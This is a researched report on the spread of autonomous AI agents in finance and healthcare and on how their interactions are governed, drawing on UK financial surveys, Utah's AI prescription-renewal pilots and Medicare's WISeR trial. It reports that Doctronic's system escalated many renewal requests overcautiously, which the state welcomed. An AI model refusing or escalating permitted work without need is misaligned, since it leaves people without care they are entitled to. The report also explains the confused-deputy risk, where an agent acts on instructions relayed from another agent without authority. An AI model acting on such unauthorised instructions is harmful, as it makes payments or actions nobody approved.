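# Autonomous AI agents in finance, healthcare, hiring and infrastructure: how far they have spread and how their interactions are governed

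## What autonomous agents are and what it means to govern their interactions

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. As their suppliers, partners and customers do the same, the agents begin to deal with one another, and somebody has to decide what rules apply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, offers a framework for deciding those rules.

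The loop works as follows. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and plans again. A piece of software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and it can pause for a human's approval. Further software, the scaffold, supplies particular tools, memory and services. Without the loop, a system does not count as an agent on Reid and colleagues' definition, however capable its model. ("Plan" and "decide" are shorthand for what the software does. They imply nothing about understanding or intent.)

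Suppose an insurer's claims department runs three agents. A triage agent turns what a customer sends in into a claim record. An assessment agent compares the record with the policy and works out what the insurer owes. A payment agent sends the money. The triage agent might open an email, find that the photographs have no date, search the attached invoice for one, enter it in the record and check for gaps, without a programmer having written out that sequence beforehand. Allianz has a similar product, Nemo, which assesses, verifies and resolves simple claims within set procedures.

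### Chatbots, agents and older automation

A chatbot's bad answer usually causes harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can act and cause harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change things in its environment, and cope with new or loosely specified tasks. Some products are both chatbots and agents, since the same chat window may answer a question and then place an order on a website. The main concern of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), is agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment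 decisions.

Trading algorithms and grid controllers also sense, act and repeat, but AI agents differ from them in handling a wider range of tasks. Tesla's Autobidder only trades a large South Australian battery's power on the electricity market, while an agent built on a language model can read a contract, query a database and write to a supplier in the same afternoon. The FCA's *Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, adds that many older systems behaved predictably once firms had deployed them. It also warns that people now apply the word "agentic" to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy, so a company that reports it "uses agents" may mean one of these.

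### A scale of autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how far it may decide and act without a human. Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes how Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels for remote undersea operation, and how the car industry grades driving automation in a similar way. For AI agents, both the FCA and the Agent Index use five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Each level is named after the role left to the human. The examples in the table are the FCA's.

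| Level | Human's role | What the agent does | Example in retail finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Acts on command | Summarises a product's terms |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works jointly with the user, who can take over at any point | Compares savings products as the customer refines the request |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for expertise or preferences | Builds a plan for switching provider |
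| L4 | Approver | Acts, but stops for sign-off at key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| L5 | Observer | Plans and executes everything while the human monitors | Executes actions within limits set earlier and logs them |

An autonomy level describes a particular use of an agent, not a model. Staufer and colleagues rate HubSpot's Breeze agents L1 to L3 while a business is designing them, and L5 once events such as a database change trigger them automatically.

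Level numbers and labels can mean different things in different sources. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI. It also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues rate some browser agents at L4 to L5. These claims can both be right, because L5 on Feng's scale means that the user can only watch or hit an emergency switch during a task, while the compendium's strictest definition requires a system that performs all tasks with no oversight. Companies may also run products capable of L5 at lower levels of autonomy. Four UK regulators, writing jointly in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), described most current deployments as agents that need close supervision and handle a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

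Escalation means passing a decision or a problem from an agent to a human, or to a higher authority, under stated conditions. It matters most at L4, where the agent calls on its user only after a failure, in a high-risk state or when it needs approval. The user may set these conditions beforehand. For example, the insurer might let its payment agent settle claims below $5,000 and send larger ones to a claims manager. One weakness is that approvals can become meaningless, and Feng and colleagues list how to prevent this as an open question.

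All five levels of the scale describe one agent and one human user, so none of them covers the payment agent, which takes its instructions from the assessment agent.

### How agents come to interact

An interaction occurs whenever one agent's behaviour depends on another's. Agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge form a multi-agent system, even if nobody meant to build one.

The most deliberate form of interaction is delegation inside one firm, where one agent gives another a task and some of its own authority. Coding tools do this when a lead agent starts several worker agents on parts of a job, though Reid and colleagues found that designed coordination was rare elsewhere in mid-2026. Agents also interact through shared documents and databases. Two employees' assistants may edit the same calendar, or the insurer's assessment agent may rely on a note that the triage agent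 left in the claim file days before.

When firms deal with each other, an agent on one side often still faces a person on the other. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed limits, and for now people still represent the suppliers. Once a supplier uses an agent too, two agents will be negotiating, even if Walmart changes nothing. Agents have already started dealing with each other on the open internet. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets consumers run agents that check in to flights and work through customer-service systems, so a company's service agent may be serving another agent.

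Agents in the same market can affect one another without any contact, and a rule about messages between agents would not cover those effects. Retailers' pricing software changes prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, which are also partly set by software. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information.

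Much of the direct communication between agents and other systems uses two technical standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and 20 of the 30 products in the Agent Index support it. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents communicate with one another, and six of the products support it, all of them platforms for businesses.

### Three settings

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent in the system. For example, an insurer that runs its own triage, assessment and payment agents can set each agent's permissions, read every log and shut down the whole system. Governance is still singular if the insurer rents the model from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent.

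Under **federated governance**, several organisations run agents in a shared setting under agreed rules. For example, the insurer's assessment agent might request quotes from building firms' agents on a platform whose terms they have all accepted. An agreement covers obligations, liability and disputes, while shared infrastructure covers such things as message formats and identity. Reid and colleagues compare this with aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators but is still routine because both work within an international framework. However, the insurer cannot inspect a builder's agent or switch it off. The same limits can apply inside a single company, since an "organisation" here may be a division or even a team with its own authority.

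When a customer's personal agent files a claim through the insurer's public website, the pipeline enters an **open environment**, where agents interact without a central authority. The insurer may not know whose agent it is, what its instructions are, or even that it is an agent.

Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a setting through its own deployment decisions. Their warning about customers' agents is in tension with that claim. An insurer that built its claims form for people can end up in an open environment because its customers started using agents, and it may still believe that it governs the whole system.

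### Four practices under strain

Suppose a storm damages a roof on 28 June, and the owner's policy begins on 1 July. The triage agent enters 9 July, a date on the repair invoice, as the date of the damage. The assessment agent finds that the policy was in force on that date, and the payment agent pays a claim that the insurer did not owe. Reid and colleagues single out four governance practices that interactions between agents make harder, and the roof claim involves all four.

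**Attribution** means establishing which agents and principals (the people or organisations the agents act for) caused an outcome. The payment log shows an approved claim and the assessment log shows a valid date, so finding the fault requires comparing all the logs with the invoice. Attribution is harder when the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, because there is no faulty step to find. Even when the faulty action is known, the insurer may be unable to trace it to an accountable person if the three agents share one login.

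**Authorisation** means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. The triage agent has no power to pay anyone, but if it tells the payment agent that the claim is approved, the payment agent may make a payment that nobody with authority approved. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, and language models are prone to it because their training does not generally teach them to question who is giving an instruction. Delegation makes authorisation harder. An assessment agent that starts ten copies of itself after a storm should pass on no more authority than it holds, and the copies should stop when it stops. Across firms, even the basics are unsettled. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the Mills Review, notes that firms need to know who authorised an agent and with what authority, but that the UK does not currently define agent identity.

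**Oversight** means keeping agents' activity visible enough for the people responsible for them to interpret it and step in. After the storm, a claims manager faces a long queue of approvals. The approval screen shows only an amount and a policy number, so the manager can't see the mistaken date introduced two agents earlier.

**Evaluation** means establishing, before and during deployment, that the system is fit for its purpose. The assessment agent could pass every test of how it applies policy dates and the pipeline would still pay this claim, so the insurer has to test the three agents together. It cannot include the builders' agents in such a test unless their owners cooperate.

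Companies have long coordinated fallible people by separating duties, limiting permissions and keeping audit trails. For example, the person who approves a payment should not also be the one who requests it. Reid and colleagues expect these practices to carry over to AI agents, but other assumptions about managing people do not. Agents' errors can spread faster than a person can intervene, identical copies repeat the same mistake, and the threat of dismissal does not deter software.

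### What "no documented governance" can mean

Documented governance means written rules on who may do what, who is responsible, what is recorded and what happens on failure. "The payment agent may not send more than $5,000" is such a rule, but it concerns only one agent. Interaction governance covers what passes between agents, and a company can have many written rules for individual agents without having any for their interactions. An example of an interaction rule is "The payment agent accepts instructions only from the assessment agent, and only with a record of how the date of damage was checked."

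The complaint that agents interact without documented governance combines four separate claims. Each needs its own evidence, because some can be true while others are false. For example, an insurer may keep strict internal rules that no law requires.

- **Organisations have no rules.** The insurer never wrote down whose instructions the payment agent may follow. Surveys and interviews test this claim, with the usual limits of asking companies about themselves.

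- **Developers publish none.** The firm that sold the agents has released nothing about how they behave towards other agents. Audits of public documents test this. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index, but that is a count of disclosure. They recorded "None found" where a search turned up nothing and kept "None" for confirmed absence, and a developer may well have rules that it does not publish.

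- **Protocols cannot express them.** If a message format has no place for who authorised a payment and up to what sum, a careful insurer cannot pass that limit on in a form that another firm's software will enforce. The test is to read the technical specifications.

- **Law does not require them.** Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported. The Mills Review nonetheless judged the FCA's overall framework sound, and Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes agents that trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law all at once. Only the legal texts can settle the matter, and the thing to look for in them is narrow. A law may hold the insurer liable for a bad decision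 on a claim and still not oblige it to write a single rule about what its agents pass to one another.

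## Surveys of AI agents in finance

Financial firms rarely publish their internal rules, so surveys are the main way to find out whether they have any. In July 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms about AI, including AI agents, and the Bank published the results on 26 October in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Two other surveys from the same year cover firms worldwide. One is by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the university's business school, and the other is by the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security non-profit.

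Two of the three surveys seem to contradict each other. The Bank of England and the FCA found that 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy, while the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 93% of organisations with agents gave them some form of autonomy.

### How many firms have agents

The Bank and FCA survey was voluntary. It covered AI ranging from machine learning to generative and agentic systems, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, and 105 of these firms completed the full version, which had the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within 12 months, which is about 84 firms with agents, 15 with plans and six with neither. Because the group is small, each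 firm accounts for about one percentage point in the agent figures.

Most of these firms used agents for internal work, above all office productivity and coding. Only 16% used them for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), cites a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

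The global figures are lower. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of the 352 financial firms surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 were adopting agentic AI. This includes 29% that were only piloting it, which leaves 23% at a more mature stage. Press reports have omitted this distinction. For example, Seers (2026) wrote that 52% of finance firms were "already using" agentic AI, which is true only if a pilot counts as use.

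Cambridge's 52% also reflects the large share of financial technology start-ups and similar firms ("fintechs") in its sample. Fintechs made up 203 of the 352 firms, and 57% of them were adopting agentic AI, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, suggests that fintechs also make up most of the firms past the pilot stage. It expects them to be using finance-specific products with built-in regulatory rules and risk limits, which firms are more willing to trust with repeatable tasks.

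In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), 62% of respondents said their organisation used agents, 27% said it did not and 11% did not know. The 62% is hard to compare with figures from other surveys because this survey counted simple task-oriented bots as agents. Among organisations with agents, 63% used them for customer service, the most common use, and 20% for trading and investment management. The first category includes chatbots and the second includes algorithmic trading. Many of these systems would not be agents in the sense used here, which may explain much of the gap between the 20% and the 9% ceiling in the British survey.

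| | Bank of England and FCA | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | July 2026 | October 2025 to January 2026 | January to March 2026 |
| Who answered | 105 UK financial firms (full survey) | 352 financial firms worldwide | 340 professionals worldwide |
| What counted | Agents deployed | Agentic AI at pilot stage or beyond | Agents in use, including simple bots |
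| Share with agents | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Outside backing | None reported | UK Foreign Office support | Commissioned by Anjuna, a security company |

None of the three surveys used a random sample. Cambridge and the Cloud Security Alliance recruited through their own and their partners' networks, and Cambridge warns that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. The same could easily be true of the British survey, since a firm that doesn't use AI has little reason to fill in a long form about it. All three surveys are therefore more likely to overstate adoption across the sector than to understate it.

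### How 2% and 93% can both be right

The Bank and the FCA asked about four degrees of autonomy:

- 80% of firms used agents for decision support, where the agent informs a person's decision.
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

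These shares add up to 150%, so a firm could report more than one. The 2% is about two firms.

The Cloud Security Alliance also used four degrees, but its shares add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents picked one answer for their whole organisation. Among those with agents, 7% said that humans made all decisions, and 55% reported limited autonomy, where the AI performs tasks under active human oversight. Another 33% reported conditional autonomy, where it acts independently in low-risk cases within set guardrails, and 5% reported high autonomy, where it acts independently even for critical actions. The 93% is the sum of the last three groups. More than half of it comes from organisations that keep a human actively involved, which many people would not call autonomous.

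The 2% counts only the top category, as a share of all firms surveyed, while the 93% counts every category except the bottom one, as a share of organisations that already have agents. Comparing the same categories as shares of all respondents removes most of the disagreement. The top category is then 5% of 62%, or about 3%, of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents, against 2% in the Bank and FCA's survey. For conditional autonomy, the figures are about 20% and 22%. The closeness is partly luck, since the categories are worded differently, but nothing here suggests that British firms are far more cautious than firms elsewhere.

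At least 46% of the British firms let agents do more than support decisions, which is more than half of those with agents. If decision support also counts as limited autonomy, the share among firms with agents is close to 100%, so the Bank and the FCA could have used their own data to publish a headline figure similar to the 93%.

Some press coverage of the figure makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Cybersecurity Dive accurately reported that 93% of firms with agents had given them "some level of autonomy". CIO Dive later shortened this to 93% of those firms "giving the agents autonomy", which omits that most of the firms kept a human in the loop.

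The 46% matters more for governance than the 2%. Its category, "executing actions within predefined rules", closely resembles the FCA's example of L5, executing actions within limits set earlier. The category doesn't specify whether a person signs off each action, so some of the 46% may run agents at L5. The 2% therefore doesn't show that a human approves nearly everything agents do in British finance.

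Who asked the questions may also have affected the answers. Anjuna sells a platform for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if readers believe that companies are giving agents autonomy faster than they are securing them. The report it commissioned recommends agent controls and presents confidential computing, the technology behind Anjuna's platform, as a promising approach. Still, the Cloud Security Alliance published the full breakdown behind the 93% and described its results as directional rather than precise. The British survey has the opposite problem, since firms answering their own regulator have some reason to describe their agents as tightly controlled. The arithmetic already explains the gap between 2% and 93% without either bias.

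Another difference is that the Bank and the FCA counted firms, while the Cloud Security Alliance counted people, some of whom worked for cloud providers, professional associations or regulators. Two people at one bank could both have answered, and a security manager may not know what the trading desk has deployed. That 11% were unsure whether their organisation used agents at all suggests that some respondents did lack this knowledge.

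### What firms reported about their governance

Among the British firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 82% of firms using AI reported having an AI framework, principles, guidelines or best practice, though the two questions may not match exactly.

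Far fewer firms reported taking steps to put such a policy into practice. About half monitored their systems after launch, and about half tested for leakage or reviewed systems periodically. Fewer than half had an incident playbook, the part of documented governance that sets out what to do when something goes wrong.

The gap is wider for systems that firms buy. Wraight, in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24% did of those from outside suppliers. For the suppliers' systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. When asked which parts of governance were difficult, 54% of firms chose applying their model-risk principles to vendors'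 models, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence.

This considerably weakens the 94% figure as evidence about interactions. If the insurer rents its assessment agent, it needs to know how the agent treats instructions from other software before it can write a sensible rule about which messages the agent may trust. Most firms in its position do not know this. The insurer could ask the vendor, but the Agent Index suggests it would find little in public documents.

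Responsibility for failures is also unsettled. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked who should be accountable for AI, 38% of regulators named the regulated financial institution, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. Deciding case by case may work when one firm uses one model, but it is awkward when two firms' agents together produce a bad payment and each firm can blame the other.

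The Cloud Security Alliance asked which governance frameworks organisations had adopted. Among frameworks written for AI, the most popular was the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, at 39%. Only 7% had adopted AIUC-1, which focuses on agents. It had been available for about six months when the survey opened, so the low figure may reflect its age more than a lack of interest. Even so, most of the AI rules these organisations follow were probably not written with agents in mind.

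Many of them would also struggle to tell whether their rules were working. In the same survey, 20% of respondents reported a known AI-related security incident and 21% were unsure whether they had had one. Nearly a third of all respondents skipped the question, perhaps because of legal duties around reporting incidents. When asked for their top three AI security risks, 33% chose excessive permissions or weak authorisation for agents and tools, and 23% chose a lack of ways to audit or trace what AI had done. These risks resemble the authorisation and attribution problems in the roof claim.

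The surveys show that at least some financial firms have written AI rules. They don't measure how firms govern interactions between agents, including whether the rules cover what agents pass to one another.

### What the growth figures measure

The Bank and FCA series also seems to show how fast AI is spreading. The share of responding firms that use AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison. A change in the mix of respondents can change the overall rate even if no firm changes its use of AI. In 2024, 118 firms responded, 50 of them UK banks. AI was used by 95% of insurers but only 57% of market infrastructure firms, such as exchanges and payment companies. A sample split evenly between these two groups would give an overall rate of 76%, while a sample with 70% insurers would give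 84%.

A survey with a different sample found much lower adoption. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The Bank and the FCA had reported 75% a few months earlier. The inclusion of property firms explains some of the gap, and firm size probably explains more, because large firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones.

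Still, the series supports the view that regulated firms are using more AI. Wraight reports that the share of systems rated highly material fell from 16% to 7% between 2024 and 2026 while the number of such systems rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. The number of responding firms grew by only two thirds, so new respondents alone are unlikely to explain the increase unless they were unusually heavy users. That is possible, because the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total.

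The kind of AI in use has also changed. In 2024, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) made up 17% of reported uses. The most common model type was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many decision trees and that lenders and insurers used long before chatbots. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories are not identical, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

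These figures do not measure the growth of agents. A firm whose only AI was a gradient-boosting model for spotting fraud counted as an AI user in 2022, 2024 and 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the review notes that surveys two years earlier largely did not address agentic AI. There is therefore no earlier British figure to compare with the 80% from July 2026.

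The Bank of England reported in 2024 that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decision-making, the same percentage as the firms with broadly autonomous agents in 2026. The match does not show that autonomy stood still, because the 2024 figure is a share of individual uses of any kind of AI, most of them not language models, and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A bank with one broadly autonomous agent among hundreds of systems would add a full firm to the 2026 count and almost nothing to the 2024 one.

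Forecasts do not fill the gap either. In December 2025, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) cited research firm Gartner's prediction that 40% of all financial services firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026. Seven months later, twice that share of the firms in the Bank and FCA's full survey had deployed them. Gartner's forecast may have been too low, but it also covered firms that would not volunteer for a survey about AI.

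## Surveys, trials and deployments in healthcare, hiring and infrastructure

The Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms how much autonomy their agents had, but many surveys in healthcare, hiring and infrastructure cover AI in general. A high adoption figure in these surveys may therefore include tools that only write drafts or make predictions. Individual deployments are often better evidence of autonomy, because a contract or trial design sets out what the software may do without human involvement. Detailed public records exist for two American programmes, Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals and a Medicare trial in which companies use AI to help decide which treatments Medicare will pay for.

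### Healthcare: tools that draft and tools that act

Many medical AI tools produce text or a number for a clinician to use. Ambient scribes, for instance, listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists them as benefits already available, along with tools for answering clinicians' questions and tools for paperwork. A scribe's mistake affects treatment only if the clinician signs the note without catching it, whereas an agent that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy has no such check unless somebody adds one.

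Hospital surveys can report high adoption of AI without counting any autonomous agents. The US government's health technology office found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Such software might estimate a patient's risk of readmission, but staff decide how to respond.

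### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of AI Policy can relax a rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main purpose of these exceptions is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time.

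Doctronic was the first medical company to get such an agreement, and its system has handled renewal requests since January 2026. When a patient requests a renewal, the system verifies the patient's identity and the original prescription, collects medical information and checks for drug interactions. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. About 190 drugs were initially eligible for renewal, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

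*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls Doctronic's system an autonomous AI agent. Its autonomy depends on the phase. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist, which is L4 on the five-level scale. In the second, the system may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, who can still refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

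Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The original agreement allowed the whole drug list to advance to the next phase after 250 prescriptions. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, and the office must approve the move.

A physician's name appears on every prescription in every phase, which makes it clear who is accountable. In the second phase, though, that physician may have approved only the protocol the system follows, without seeing the patient's request, and so may have had no chance to catch a mistake.

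### What the first five months showed

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, so the system would have renewed about 2% of all requests without either physician's support.

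The 97% agreement rate is generous because second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first physician questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. They would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first physicians accepted if they had reviewed those too. The state's slides give a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

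These reviewers were all Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a side effect, the physician reading its summary might have seen nothing wrong, and the case would have counted as agreement. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

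The system erred more often on the side of caution. The physicians considered 31% of its escalations overly cautious, which amounts to about nine in every 100 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians time, but the system could then approve some requests that it now rightly escalates. The state says that, under its agreements, a company gains nothing by escalating less.

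A perfect record over 250 prescriptions would still leave a good deal of uncertainty about rare harms. If the system got 1.2% of renewals for a group of drugs seriously wrong, the group would still have about a 5% chance of passing with no serious errors. The physicians' review limits the damage while it covers every case. Once the company checks only a tenth of cases, and only afterwards, most serious errors would reach the patient unless the pharmacist noticed them.

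The evidence on actual harm is still early. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as posing no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to affect ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

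### Objections and new pilots in Utah

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because the prescriber has to check for side effects and new interactions and may need to adjust the dose. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. That addresses the board's concern about the first phase, but in the second phase most renewals would go out without a physician seeing them. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

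Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, raised two further concerns in *JAMA Health Forum*, TechTarget reports. One was that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. The state, whose slides list Mello as a member of its advisory group, later updated the terms to clarify liability. The other was "scope creep", where a vendor changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. So far the state has shortened the drug list, removing butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Doctronic hopes to add drugs, possibly including injectable ones, once it has shown that the system is safe.

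Utah's programme has grown. A second company, Legion Health, has an agreement to renew psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce describes this agreement as narrower than Doctronic's, with the same ban on controlled substances and a similar phased review. A third company, August AI, has permission to renew routine prescriptions but had not started by early October 2026. According to the state's slides, there are about 40 new proposals.

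The largest step was from renewing prescriptions to issuing first ones. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI diagnoses mild or moderate acne from facial images and structured clinical data, then chooses among treatments the company set in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second 500, and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The AI may prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and it must block or escalate any patient who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

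| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | One physician reviews every renewal beforehand | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand |
| Second stage | The system sends renewals to the pharmacist; the company checks 10% | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
| Third stage | The company checks a random sample | Auditors check at least 10% every month |
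| Condition for leaving the first stage | 250 prescriptions in a drug group, agreed benchmarks and state approval | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions, over hundreds of cases |

Nolla's rules also require a return to full physician review after a serious adverse event, which must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours. According to the company's own figures, clinicians agreed with over 96% of Nolla's recommendations in earlier real cases, just above the required 95%.

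### Medicare's WISeR trial

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, will pay for a treatment. Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, which means getting an insurer's permission before treatment. In January 2026 the programme began requiring it for a list of procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The list includes steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers these services prone to waste or fraud.

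In WISeR, one technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor's office submits a request, and the company reviews it with the help of software and sends back a decision. CMS invited the companies to use AI and machine learning, which could range from a language model that reads medical records to a much older kind of classifier. WISeR is therefore a trial of AI-assisted decisions, but not necessarily of agents.

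The main limit on the software is that a human clinician must review every denial, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. The rule covers wrongful denials, the error CMS most needs to prevent, but not delays, which can also keep a patient from treatment.

Payment is the most disputed part of the design. The companies receive a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim, so they can earn more by refusing more. To counter this incentive, CMS takes away a company's payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and reduces its pay for poor scores on quality measures. The appeal penalty works only if patients appeal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over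 certain claims to the companies.

Early figures from Texas suggest that human review made a large difference. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% were after a physician had reviewed the others. Physicians therefore approved about 22 more of every 100 requests, which is more than half of those not approved at first. These requests would have gone without approval if the first answer had been final. Some of them may have lacked paperwork, so this is not an error rate for the software.

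### Delays and effects under WISeR

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gave 5 January as the target date for the companies' online portals. Letters that CMS sent between January and March describe problems at some of the companies. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona by late February. Innovaccer's Ohio portal was still not working by 5 February, a deadline CMS had already extended by a month. In Washington state, CMS questioned Virtix Health about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials.

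Genzeon took responsibility and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a shortened start-up period and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Most of these failures were in ordinary administration, such as sending letters and running a website, and could have happened without AI.

The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026), writing for the EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that about 1,000 pages of records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious, concluding that the later batch of letters does not establish that patients lost care they needed. Doctors' complaints are good evidence that a problem exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

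The *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office includes figures on waiting times from a hospital association's survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. Cantwell opposes the programme, and 16 hospitals in one of six states are a small sample, but the reported delays are consistent with the backlogs in CMS's own letters.

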